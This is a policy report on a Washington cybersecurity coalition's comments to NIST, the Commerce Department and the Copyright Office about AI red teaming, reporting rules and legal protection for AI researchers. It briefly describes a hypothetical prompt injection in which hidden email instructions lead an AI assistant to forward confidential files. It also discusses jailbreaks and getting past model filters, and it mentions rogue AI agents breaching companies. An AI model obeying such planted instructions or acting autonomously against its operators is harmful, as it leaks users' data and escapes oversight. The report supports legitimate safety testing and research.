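# The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's comments in US government AI security proceedings

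## The Center, its coalitions and their first response to the 2023 AI order

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law is a nonprofit in Washington that runs coalitions of security and technology companies. When a US government agency asks for views on cybersecurity, one of these coalitions often responds in writing. Since 2023, many of the agencies' questions have been about artificial intelligence: how to test AI models, who may test them without the developer's permission, what developers must report to the government, and how to secure AI systems in use.

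The Center says it began in 2017 inside the Cybersecurity Services group of Venable, a law firm. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce, which exist to advance their members' common interests. The Center also calls itself independent, and in some press releases a think tank, but its leaders also work for Venable. According to the Center's *Board Members* page, executive director Ari Schwartz is Venable's managing director of cybersecurity services and policy, and deputy director Bri Law is a senior project manager there. The board includes academics from Duke and Carnegie Mellon and executives from Cisco and the security company Zscaler. It is probably safest to read a filing from one of the Center's coalitions like one from a trade association, as informed but written with the members in mind.

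Three of the coalitions matter for AI. The Cybersecurity Coalition, which first met in December 2017, represents its member companies on general cybersecurity policy. The Better Identity Coalition, launched early in 2018, works on how people prove who they are online. The Hacking Policy Council, the newest of the three, filed most of the early AI comments. The Center has hosted several other coalitions, on subjects such as data centres and hardware vulnerabilities.

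### Who sits on the Hacking Policy Council

The Center launched the Hacking Policy Council on April 13, 2023, to improve the legal position of people who look for security holes in other people's products. The Center's launch announcement (2023) lists the founding members as Bugcrowd, Google, HackerOne, Intel, Intigriti and Luta Security. The goals the Center published that day did not include AI. The Council's current page includes a better legal environment for "AI red teaming" among its goals, so AI was added later to an existing agenda about security research. This history helps explain why the Council, in its AI filings, tends to start with what already works for ordinary software and ask how far it applies to AI.

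The same page lists the current members of the advisory committee: Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd, Brian Gorenc of Trend Micro, Katie Noble of Intel, Rob Spiger of Microsoft, Marilyn Vandermarliere of Intigriti, and Charley Snyder, whom the Center introduced in 2023 as Google's representative.

Some of these firms sell services that help companies find weaknesses in their systems. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to try to break in within agreed limits. A vulnerability disclosure policy costs less. The company publishes rules for how outsiders may look for flaws and report them. A bug bounty adds payment for valid reports. HackerOne sells bug bounties, penetration tests and AI red teaming. Bugcrowd and Intigriti are in the same business. SiliconANGLE's *New initiatives seek to promote favorable environment for good-faith security research* (2023) describes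 Bugcrowd as a crowdsourced cybersecurity company.

So some members stand to gain when a government document recommends outside testing. In HackerOne's *Unlocking Trust in AI*, Cohen promotes the company's AI red teaming partly on the grounds that such testing is becoming "a regulatory and business imperative". HackerOne's *Comments on NIST Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urges NIST to include bug bounties, which the company sells, in AI security guidance, calling them "a mature, widely adopted security practice".

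None of this makes the advice bad. Google, Intel and Microsoft are buyers in the same trade, because they receive the reports and pay for them, and Google and Microsoft also build AI systems that outsiders want to test. A position that suits both groups has therefore been checked to some degree. It may also leave out whatever they could not agree on, which matters when the Council asks governments for something its members could do themselves.

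### How a comment proceeding works

Before an agency settles a rule or a piece of guidance, it usually publishes a draft or a request for information (RFI) and sets a deadline for replies, which anyone may send. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards and guidance, issued the RFI that followed the 2023 AI order. The Federal Register notice of December 21, 2023 gave the public until February 2, 2024 to reply through a government website, by email or by post. NIST reserved the right to ignore late submissions.

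NIST's public list of the replies has about 240 entries. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, a nurses' union, Greenpeace, twenty states filing jointly and about a dozen people who gave no name. The Council filed a reply, and HackerOne, Google, Intel and Microsoft filed separately, so some companies gave NIST their views twice, once under their own name and once through the Council. The repetition is of limited importance, because comments are not votes and NIST need not agree with any of them.

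An agency making a binding rule must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike the rule down if it does not. NIST's guidance is mostly voluntary, and NIST can disregard comments on it without explanation. This makes influence over the guidance hard to trace. If a phrase from a filing appears in the final text, NIST may have adopted it because of that filing or because many other commenters requested the same thing.

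The AI order called for both guidelines and mandatory reporting. President Biden signed it as Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Engaging with AI Executive Orders*. The order told NIST to write guidelines for testing AI models by July 2024. It also used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of "dual-use foundation models" report test results to the government. Roughly, these are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that could seriously help someone build weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks or evade human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses.

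The two parts were connected because companies had to report the results of tests run under NIST's guidance. The wording of that voluntary guidance would therefore affect what companies had to report, so anyone with a view on what counts as a test had reason to share it with NIST early.

### Two meanings of "red teaming"

The order called the testing "AI red-teaming", a term from computer security. NIST's *red team* glossary entry defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation's defences. The defenders learn what damage a successful attack would have done and which of their measures worked.

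The definition in the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is much wider. It describes "a structured testing effort" that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the developer. Dedicated teams using an attacker's methods do the testing "most often", so tests that don't involve an attacker can also qualify. The examples of flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations of the system, and risks from misuse.

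Two hypothetical cases show how the definitions differ. Suppose an AI assistant reads a company's incoming email, and a stranger sends a message with hidden instructions that cause the assistant to forward confidential files. That is a security flaw, because an outsider has obtained files the company meant to protect, and a traditional red team would look for it. Now suppose a model that screens job applications gives lower scores to equally qualified applicants from one ethnic group. That is a trustworthiness flaw, because the model is unfair even though there has been no break-in or leak. The order's definition covers both cases, but NIST's glossary definition does not cover the second.

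The term "red teaming" had recently been used in this wide sense. In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, members of the public tried to make language models from several companies misbehave, with White House backing. Council members were among the judges. Afterwards, the White House's *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) listed bias, discrimination and privacy among the risks that such outside testing can identify.

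### The Geiger and Chopra analysis

Harley Geiger, the Council's first coordinator, was one of those judges. After the order came out, he and Tanvi Chopra published an analysis of its testing provisions on the Center's website. The analysis is generally favorable to the order and contains most of the positions the Council later took on AI.

Geiger and Chopra first observed that "AI red-teaming", as the order defined it, could cover many kinds of test, including tests of security and of whether a system stays within the limits its developer set. They thought NIST might narrow the term when it wrote its guidelines, but the White House budget office had already used the order's definition in a draft memo on how agencies should use AI.

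In their view, the definition's breadth is a problem mainly because it encourages people to treat different tests as interchangeable. Red teaming in the traditional sense should not replace penetration tests, disclosure programmes, bug bounties or automated scanning, but the order's definition arguably covers all of them. A red team exercise might simulate one plausible attacker taking one route into a system, whereas a bug bounty has many people each try whatever occurs to them. An organisation that ran only the red team exercise could truthfully report that it had "red-teamed" its model and still have missed flaws that a bug bounty would have caught.

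Council members sell several of the tests on the list, so this argument protects their market. But people without that interest have made much the same complaint, which is less about the range of tests than about using one name for all of them. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls using the term for all AI testing "often misleading" and describes red teaming as a single phase in a longer process. CSET would still like a shared definition that accounts for both safety and security.

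*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a later comparison of red teaming in cybersecurity and AI, describes the cybersecurity practice as mature, with established tools and a strong culture of responsible disclosure. AI red teaming is recent and has had much less time to develop these. When a government uses the term for AI testing, it gives that testing the reputation of cybersecurity red teaming, whether or not the methods are as well developed.

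Geiger and Chopra also argue that testing of any kind is only one safeguard among several. A security programme also needs risk assessment, a process for fixing flaws, and a plan for when something goes wrong. They expected the broader guidance under the order to cover these things, and the Council repeated the point in its February 2024 comments to NIST.

Geiger and Chopra's sharpest criticism is that independent researchers, who choose their own targets and may not have asked permission first, are "glaringly missing" from the order, under which testers would work with the developer. This is slightly overstated, because the order did call for recommendations to federal agencies on "external testing for AI", as Geiger and Chopra note. But an agency can follow those recommendations by hiring a contractor, so the order offered nothing to researchers who test without an invitation.

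### Legal protection for testers

The omission matters because testing someone else's system without permission can be illegal. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, forbids unauthorised access to computers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software.

Security researchers had some legal protection by 2023. Section 1201 has an exemption for them, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields organisations that share information about threats. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. This roughly means testing done solely to find or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to make people safer.

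Because these protections refer to "security", it is unclear whether any of them apply to someone who shows that a hiring model discriminates, since discrimination is not a security flaw. Geiger and Chopra asked agencies to clarify what the existing protections cover and to extend them where they fall short.

Some of the best evidence from the period about the risks of testing AI systems is in Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, written by researchers who do such testing. They knew of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting how closely its image generator copied existing work. The researchers also feared lawsuits, but their examples of legal action come from traditional security work. They acknowledge that their sample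 is skewed because it leaves out everyone whom the uncertainty had already deterred. The chilling effect they describe is plausible, but nobody had measured it.

The Council addressed the legal question on December 12, 2023, in a statement titled "AI red teaming – Recommendations for legal clarity and liability protections". Longpre and colleagues quote its central request, that governments should "clarify and extend legal protections for independent AI red teaming". In a later Center article, *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, Geiger and Chopra restate the Council's case that researchers test AI for inaccuracy, discrimination, toxic language, fake intimate images and copyright infringement, but legal protections and companies' own disclosure policies generally don't cover such flaws.

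The second half of that complaint is awkward for the Council, because companies write their own policies and Google was a founding member. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service for popular AI systems, including Google's, prohibited much of the research in question, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). A change in the law would not have stopped a developer from closing a researcher's account, so they asked the companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow the disclosure rules or suspend their accounts. OpenAI widened its own protections somewhat after seeing an early draft. AI researchers still lacked full protection after the order ended. CyberScoop reported that in 2026 HackerOne was promoting a "Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor" to extend to AI the freedom that security researchers already had.

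In 2023 the Council directed its requests to the government, and it soon had two opportunities to pursue them. On December 21, nine days after the statement, NIST published its RFI on the order. The same day, the Council filed comments with the Copyright Office supporting a Section 1201 exemption for AI research.

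## Filings on the order's guidance and reporting rules, 2024

In its request, NIST (2023) asked not only about red teaming but also about labelling AI-generated content, international standards, and a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary handbook for organisations that build or use AI. NIST accepted replies of up to 25 pages and was most interested in information people could act on.

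NIST asked where red teaming falls short, which other practices could fill the gaps, who belongs on a team, whether small companies can afford it, and whether to test a model, a system or a whole deployment. It also asked how exercises should differ by type of risk, and its examples roughly separated security from other risks before anyone replied. Its example of a security risk was help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its examples of risks to individuals and society were discriminatory output and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

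### The February filing

The Council replied on February 2, 2024, the day of the deadline, and commented only on testing and red teaming. It emphasized the difference between security and non-security testing, as Mitchell (2024) reported in *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role*.

The difference affects what counts as a failure and who can fix it. When a red team attacks the email assistant described earlier, the assistant fails if confidential files get out, and engineers can then block the route. A test of the hiring model has no attacker. It measures a gap between groups over many applications, and somebody has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. The remedy may be to retrain the model or stop using it, which a security team usually can't decide.

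Misuse is harder to classify. If a model gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent to anyone who asks, a traditional security tester might find no vulnerability because nobody has broken in, yet NIST treated this as a security risk in its notice. Guidance that sends security flaws to one team and other flaws to another has to specify whether such cases count as security flaws, and so does a law that protects only security researchers.

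The Hacking Policy Council also repeated Geiger and Chopra's point that testing should be "only one component" of a wider programme, alongside risk assessment, vulnerability management and incident response. In the email assistant example, risk assessment is how the company decides to test the assistant before a chatbot that has no access to private files. Vulnerability management is the routine for receiving a report of the flaw, ranking it, fixing it and checking the fix. Incident response is what the company does if a criminal finds the flaw first. Security professionals would hardly dispute any of this, but it was worth telling NIST because the order gave red teaming so much prominence that a developer might have thought it was all they needed to do.

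### HackerOne and the other February filers

HackerOne makes the same argument in its own letter. The two letters probably share some drafting, because both thank NIST for the chance to comment on "this important proposal", although NIST had not proposed anything.

HackerOne (2024) also asked for a technical guide describing the purpose, method, goals and performance measures of each major type of AI test. It offered its own practice as a model, reporting that engagements of 15 to 60 days had worked best for examining particular aspects of safety, as had paying testers a mix of fixed fees and rewards for results. It said testers need precise objectives. If the task is only to make a model produce an image of some harmful subject, people will submit images that technically qualify but show nothing useful, so the task should specify what the image must contain. Because the work can expose testers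 to disturbing material, HackerOne also recommended asking for their explicit consent and offering them mental health support.

HackerOne's other main request was for disclosure processes and "bias bounties" for flaws unrelated to security. A bias bounty pays outsiders for finding unfairness in a system, and HackerOne had helped Twitter run one in 2021. HackerOne wanted companies to handle these reports separately from security reports, because judging them takes different skills. It also wanted existing liability protections to cover the people who make them. HackerOne sells this kind of programme and told NIST it was "best positioned" to help companies deploy AI responsibly, but its proposal still addresses a real gap. A researcher who finds that a hiring model discriminates may have nowhere to report it, and a technical guide to testing would not create a reporting channel.

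Organizations well outside the security industry also complained about the term "red teaming". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which reviews the replies to NIST, quotes Google describing the term as a "catch-all" that is "confusing and potentially counter-productive". The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asked for aligned definitions and global standards. OpenAI, Mozilla and the Consumer Technology Association were among many that wanted NIST to distinguish tests of a model from tests of a system, meaning the model plus its data, interface and other software.

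That division differs from the Council's, and a tester needs both. The email assistant's flaw is a security flaw, but only a system test would reveal it, because a model tested on its own has no mailbox from which to forward files. Many filers asked for clearer terms, so if NIST supplied them, nobody could credit the Council in particular.

The Council was the only one of the Center's groups to take part under its own name. NIST's list of respondents does not include the Center, the Cybersecurity Coalition, or three of the Council's founding members (Bugcrowd, Intigriti and Luta Security), so the joint letter was those three members' only visible participation in the proceeding.

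NIST published several draft documents in the spring of 2024, including the generative AI companion. The Hacking Policy Council's *What We Do* page lists no comments on them. Between April and early July, the Council wrote to other parts of the government about vulnerability disclosure, cyber incident reporting and shipping. It returned to NIST's AI work in September, after NIST published the draft most closely tied to the agency's red-teaming assignment.

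### The draft on misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), numbered AI 800-1, is draft voluntary guidance on the risk that people will deliberately use a powerful model to do harm. The AI Safety Institute, then a unit of NIST, wrote the draft, which came out on July 26, 2024. NIST presents it as part of its work on evaluation and red-teaming guidelines. The harms it covers include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and fake intimate images of real people. The institute left out bias, discrimination and hallucination, and referred readers to other guidance for those.

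Under the draft, a developer starts before the model exists by writing "threat profiles", each of which names a capability, a type of attacker and a harmful task the attacker might accomplish. For each profile, the developer estimates the damage and how much the model would help compared with tools the attacker already has. The developer then predicts the new model's abilities from those of similar models and decides how much risk would be unacceptable, weighing the benefits. Later steps include protecting the model from theft, measuring the risk, making sure the risk is under control before release, and watching for misuse after it.

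The institute acknowledged how uncertain the measurements are. An inexpensive benchmark may suggest a dangerous ability that the model doesn't show under realistic conditions. Real attackers may be willing to spend more time on a model than evaluators do, and some realistic tests would be too dangerous or unethical to run. There were also few good ways to check whether a safeguard would work in practice.

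This draft offered outside testers more than the order did. The GETTING-Plurality Research Network, based at Harvard, welcomed the draft's recommendations for independent safety research and external testing. Geiger and Chopra had complained in 2023 that the order lacked them.

The Council filed comments on September 9. Its public list gives their title and date but no summary of what the Council asked for. Its members' own filings can't establish this, because a member writing alone can ask for things the others oppose.

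Other industry groups left a fuller record. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents businesses of all kinds, was largely critical of the draft. It objected that the draft put unrealistic responsibilities on the original developers of models and left out others in the chain, such as companies that adapt a model or build products on it. It worried that the guidance would discourage open-source AI. It also told NIST that the draft contained nothing specific on how to conduct red-teaming tests, although the order had called for such guidance. HackerOne had asked for much the same guidance in February.

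The Frontier Model Forum (2024) was much more favorable to the draft, although its members include the companies the draft was aimed at. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this nonprofit, so Google and Microsoft belonged to both the Forum and the Council. The Forum praised the attention to security and to the limits of measurement, and did not object to the focus on developers. It wanted the institute to say what kind of outside expert counts as relevant. For biological threats, it suggested people such as virologists with laboratory experience. Like many of the February filers, it also asked for a clear distinction between models and systems, since a deployed product often has safeguards that the model alone lacks.

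Both groups wanted the institute to explicitly adopt "marginal risk", the extra danger a model adds to what people can already do. A model that repeats dangerous instructions adds little if a search engine gives them just as easily. The Chamber wrote as though the draft lacked this standard. The Forum read the draft more accurately on this point, noticing that one of the recommended practices already called for the comparison without using the term.

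Neither letter discusses a weakness of the marginal risk test. The draft counts other AI models among the tools an attacker already has, so if each new model helps an attacker only slightly more than the last, every model could pass the test while the total danger grows a great deal. The Forum did allow that some harms call for an absolute measure. For bias, it thought that whether a system is biased at all matters more than how it compares with the alternatives.

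They also differed over publication. The Chamber asked NIST to confirm that companies need not publish the documents the draft recommends, because they could reveal how a company handles misuse. The draft already allowed developers to share them only with "select parties". The Forum accepted more openness. It suggested that developers publish some of their test questions so outsiders could check the method, and keep the rest secret so attackers could not study the full test and later models could not train on it. SIIA, a software trade association, was concerned instead that the science did not yet support some of the practices, and asked the institute to label them "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed.

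### The reporting rule

On the day the Council filed its comments on misuse, another Commerce Department agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule under the order requiring leading AI developers to report on their development work, cybersecurity measures and red-teaming results (*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). The Bureau had sent a one-off survey to selected AI companies in January 2024, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The rule would have required companies to answer such questions regularly.

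Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* sets out the thresholds. A company would notify the Bureau every quarter about any model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and about any computing cluster that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second over sufficiently fast connections. The notice would also cover plans for the next six months. A cluster that just met its threshold would need a million seconds at full speed, a little under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs don't reach full speed, so a month is more likely, which means any company with such a cluster could train a reportable model within one quarter.

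After the notification, the Bureau would send the developer questions. These had to cover red-teaming results and the protection of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), but LawAI points out that the questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. The Bureau could have asked about almost anything related to the developer's models.

Commerce's proposed reporting rule invited comments on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and the collection and storage of sensitive data, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Storage was a serious matter because a government file of red-teaming results from several developers would describe many ways around their safeguards, making it a valuable target for theft.

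The Council filed on October 10, a day before the deadline. Its list again gives only the title and date. The subject was close to its usual work, which included a June 2023 position statement on how governments should receive and handle vulnerability reports, but that doesn't show whether it supported this rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought the Bureau had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones.

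### After the order

The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the rule rested mainly on the order and the Defense Production Act. The revocation left the Act in place but removed the instruction to use it to require these reports. Days later, in a further order reprinted by CustomsMobile, Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old one. With the link between NIST's guidance and compulsory reports gone, the definition of a red-teaming test mattered less to developers.

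The misuse guidance was less exposed to the order's revocation because it was voluntary and NIST had tied it to a statute, the National AI Initiative Act, as well as to the order. The institute had released a second draft on January 15, five days before the revocation. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft*, the new draft had more guidance for other companies in the supply chain and more detail on timelines. The added supply-chain guidance partly addressed the Chamber's complaint. The guidance still did not cover bias, and the second draft made this more explicit, as the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) noted in comments it sent in March.

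NIST seems not to have finished the document that year. In late September 2025, a tracker kept by TrustThink still listed the January text as a draft. The government did return to testing advanced models, but made the tests voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing how well such models can hack, a few weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies.

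## The copyright rulemaking on AI research, 2023 to 2024

Section 1201 bans getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc, even if the person then does nothing that infringes copyright. A lock qualifies only if getting access requires some information or process applied with the copyright owner's authority. Someone who breaks the ban can be sued and sometimes prosecuted.

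Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from the ban. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress decides. Supporters have to show that the ban itself probably hinders lawful uses of some class of works, or will within three years. An exemption can't help if a contract or a company's policy is stopping people, and the AI case was eventually decided on this point.

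The existing exemption for security researchers covered good-faith testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability". As Geiger and Chopra had pointed out, it was unclear whether this included flaws such as discrimination. In April 2024, the Justice Department's computer crime section told the Copyright Office that the exemption might be too narrow for research outside security, and recommended clarifying or amending it to cover research into bias and other harmful outputs.

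### What the Council asked for

Jonathan Weiss, an individual petitioner, made the original request for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. In its comments of December 21, 2023, the Hacking Policy Council supported Weiss but proposed a broader exemption for "good-faith AI alignment research" on any kind of AI system. Its reply of March 19, 2024 changed "alignment" to "trustworthiness". Geiger later explained that either word would work, but that NIST and the international standards bodies used "trustworthiness". Weiss also adopted the broader version.

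The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) gives the full wording of the proposed exemption. The Council wrote this August 20 letter with researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford after meeting the Copyright Office. The exemption would have allowed people to get past locks on computer programs solely for "good-faith testing or investigation of bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". They would have had to work in a setting designed to avoid harm, use the results mainly to make the system more trustworthy, and not help anyone infringe copyright. The exemption would not have given them a defence under other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

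Most of this wording follows the security exemption, including a condition that fits AI badly. The researcher had to be working on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer system with the permission of its owner or operator. That condition suits software on a laptop, but a chatbot runs on its provider's servers, and the Council wanted to protect researchers who tested without the provider's permission. Read literally, the Council's wording would have left most of them out.

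As evidence of harm to research, the letter also cited an open letter, signed by more than 350 researchers and other professionals, about the chilling effect of account suspensions and possible legal action. One team studying jailbreaks had written that it ran only a small experiment because of rate limits (caps on how often an account can use a service) and the risk of suspension. The letter also described what appears to be the case of the artist whom Midjourney suspended, and said the company had put a warning in its terms that it would pursue people whose knowing infringement cost it money.

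Participants gave more examples at the U.S. Copyright Office's hearing on April 17, 2024 (*Section 1201 Public Hearing*, 2024). Shayne Longpre, whose paper on safe harbors had described the suspensions by AI companies, said colleagues in his MIT lab had considered a trustworthiness study, read the developer's terms and emailed the company. It never replied, and they were left worrying about liability. HackerOne's Ilona Cohen said that testers hired to examine a customer's product sometimes find a fault in another company's underlying model, and that there was concern about whether to report it.

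These reports of people delaying or scaling back useful work are believable, but they mostly concern user accounts and terms of service. None of the examples in the letter or at the hearing involved a company threatening a researcher under Section 1201. The Council replied that the Office had not required lawsuits or threatening letters as proof when it considered related exemptions.

### The opponents

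The Joint Creators, a group of trade associations for films, music, video games and news, objected mainly to the proposal's breadth. Their lawyer, Steven Englund, said AI was now so common that the exemption could apply to the locks on video games and the login systems of streaming services. He called its scope "any software under the sun". Geiger answered that several existing exemptions cover computer programs in general, and that an exemption limited to programs running AI was narrower.

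Geiger was right about the comparison, but it didn't resolve the concern. Michael Ayers represented AACS LA, which licenses the encryption on Blu-ray discs. He asked whether the exemption would cover testing whether a Blu-ray player that uses AI to sharpen the picture treats faces of different races differently. Geiger called this a "terrific example" of the research he had in mind, and it probably is worth studying. But Ayers had raised it as a cause for alarm, and he soon pointed out that such research could involve breaking encryption, which is a much clearer case of circumvention than opening a second account.

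David Taylor, representing DVD CCA, which licenses DVD encryption, objected that the record contained too little evidence. He said security researchers had won their exemption by bringing the Office concrete examples over several proceedings, and the AI researchers could not simply rely on that record. Geiger thought the Council had supplied enough evidence, since it had identified the digital locks, the programs they protected and the people affected, and only had to show that harm was more likely than not.

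ACT | The App Association, which represents app developers, was the most sympathetic opponent. Its president, Morgan Reed, agreed that testing for bias was important but doubted that copyright law was the right way to address it. He asked whether companies could still block an unknown hacker who might be malicious. Geiger said they could, because the exemption would only remove liability under Section 1201 afterwards. Reed also pointed out that people from Microsoft and Google advised the Council, so the industry might solve the problem faster by talking to researchers. Geiger replied that researchers couldn't negotiate with every operator of an AI system, and that trying to do so would compromise their independence.

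This was a fair answer about the industry as a whole, but a weaker one about the Council's own members.

Englund raised the objection that mattered most in the end, that the Office had no power to help if fear of breaking a service's terms was stopping projects. He had searched the researchers' open letter for any mention of Section 1201 or circumvention and found none. Longpre replied that the letter referred to legal reprisal generally because it was a community letter, not a legal brief. Geiger said the Council was concerned with the technical barriers that companies put up after someone breaks their terms, not with the terms themselves.

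### Support inside the government

In May 2024, Senator Mark Warner urged the Office to consider extending the security exemption to safety flaws, including bias and other harmful outputs. He also wanted any exemption to include clear signs of good faith, and the Council pointed to its list of conditions.

The Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, on exemptions. NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) supported an exemption close to the Council's, but without the condition about devices and permission. NTIA considered the research fair use and accepted that fear of Section 1201 was adding to the chilling effect. If the Office would not grant a new exemption, NTIA wanted it to read the existing one more broadly, arguing that a biased output could itself be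 a "security flaw or vulnerability".

But NTIA also thought several of the barriers on the Council's list were not legally technological protection measures, and it asked the Copyright Office to say so explicitly if it agreed.

### A blocked researcher

Suppose a company offers the biased hiring model as an online service built on generative AI, and its terms of service forbid testing for bias. A researcher who opens an account and tests whether the model treats ethnic groups differently breaks a contract, but she does not bypass a technical access control, because a term is only a promise. The Council, NTIA, Taylor and Englund all agreed on this.

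A fair test needs many applications, so the researcher soon reaches the limit on requests from one account. The Council counted rate limits as access controls. NTIA thought they probably weren't, because the limit takes effect only after she has been using the program for a while. NTIA took a similar view of opening a second account after the company suspends her first, since the company has given her an account that works. That reasoning would not cover breaking into the company's servers to restore the suspended account.

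NTIA worried that, under the opposite view, anyone who rejoined a website after a suspension could be violating Section 1201 and possibly committing a crime. It cited *Sandvig v. Barr*, a 2020 case about researchers who planned to give false information to job sites to test them for discrimination. The court held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

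A filter is harder to classify, because whether it acts as a lock on copyrighted work depends on what it blocks. If a filter stops the service from answering questions about ethnicity and a researcher gets an answer anyway, it is difficult to name the copyrighted work she has gained access to. Taylor compared this to cheating in a video game, where the program behaves differently but the player already had access to it. But a filter might also hide the company's written instructions to the model. Those instructions may be copyrighted, and NTIA thought that getting past a safeguard to read them would count as circumvention.

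If NTIA was right, an exemption would not help her with the rate limit or the second account, because there would be no Section 1201 violation to excuse. It would protect her from a Section 1201 claim over the hidden instructions. The company could still close her account or sue her for breach of contract.

### The refusal

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024 on the advice of the Register, Shira Perlmutter, who gave her reasons in the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024). She nevertheless agreed with the Council that "AI trustworthiness research" was a coherent enough category to consider, despite complaints from the disc-encryption bodies that it had no limits, and that the research was likely noninfringing.

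But she first narrowed the proposal to generative AI systems that companies offer online, because almost all the evidence concerned those systems. No one had shown that Section 1201 was obstructing research on other kinds of AI or on AI inside devices. Supporters had cited research on open models, which researchers can download and run themselves, but had not identified any that had been hindered. She quoted Longpre and colleagues' finding that independent research concentrated on Meta's open models because nobody could close the researcher's account. This was good evidence that companies' control over accounts was holding research back, so it counted against an exemption from copyright law.

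She also noticed the problem with the permission condition. People who already have the provider's authorisation don't need an exemption, and the evidence was about people who lacked it.

The two remaining grounds for refusal were that the harm came from companies' control of their own online services and that the research methods at issue probably didn't fall under Section 1201. The Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, told reporters that NTIA tends to look at these questions as policy, while the Office asks what the statute allows it to do, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The two agencies were closer on the legal status of researchers' methods, though, than their opposite recommendations imply.

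### How much of a win

IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) treated the outcome as a denial. Geiger and Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, said AI red-teamers had "cause to celebrate". They said the Office had clarified that the common practices of using jailbreaks, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around rate limits do not by themselves violate Section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* took a similar view and credited the company's advocacy along with the Council's.

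The Council had asked for this in its March reply, at the hearing and again in August, requesting a written statement if the Office thought these barriers fell outside the law. It was a sensible fallback, because to get an exemption the Council had to argue that Section 1201 covered things like second accounts. If the Office had agreed but refused the exemption for some other reason, researchers would have been worse off than before. The Council's win was therefore largely that the Office rejected its argument that Section 1201 applied.

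The contribution of the Council's advocacy is harder to judge because NTIA had pressed for the same clarification with a detailed legal argument, and the Register had to report and comment on NTIA's views.

"Do not violate" is also a little too strong. The Register's summary of her reasons said the research conduct was "unlikely" to implicate Section 1201. She did not decide which copyrighted works, if any, a model's safeguards protect, or whether AI models themselves are under copyright. A researcher who is sued could cite her opinion, but it does not bind a court. Later in their article, Geiger and Chopra write more carefully that researchers using these methods "may not be liable". They also acknowledge that breaking encryption to study bias probably remains illegal, and that other anti-hacking laws still apply.

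"Partial win" is a reasonable description of the change in legal risk, but it fits the harms the Council had documented less well. A company that had suspended a researcher before October 2024 could still suspend researchers afterward, and a lab that had abandoned a project because of the terms of service still faced the same terms.

### Voluntary protection and the next review

Companies can fix that part themselves, as Longpre and colleagues had asked them to. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a voluntary commitment for organisations whose AI systems outsiders want to test.

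It is difficult to get enough companies to make the promise. At the 2024 hearing, Amit Elazari of OpenPolicy, who co-founded a project that supplies similar contract language for security research, said that companies had still not broadly adopted it, even with government encouragement. Cohen argued at the same hearing that bias bounties and research access programmes could not replace an exemption because they did not cover every provider or every researcher. HackerOne's safe harbor has the same limitation. It may be more useful with companies that already welcome outside testing than with those that suspend people for it.

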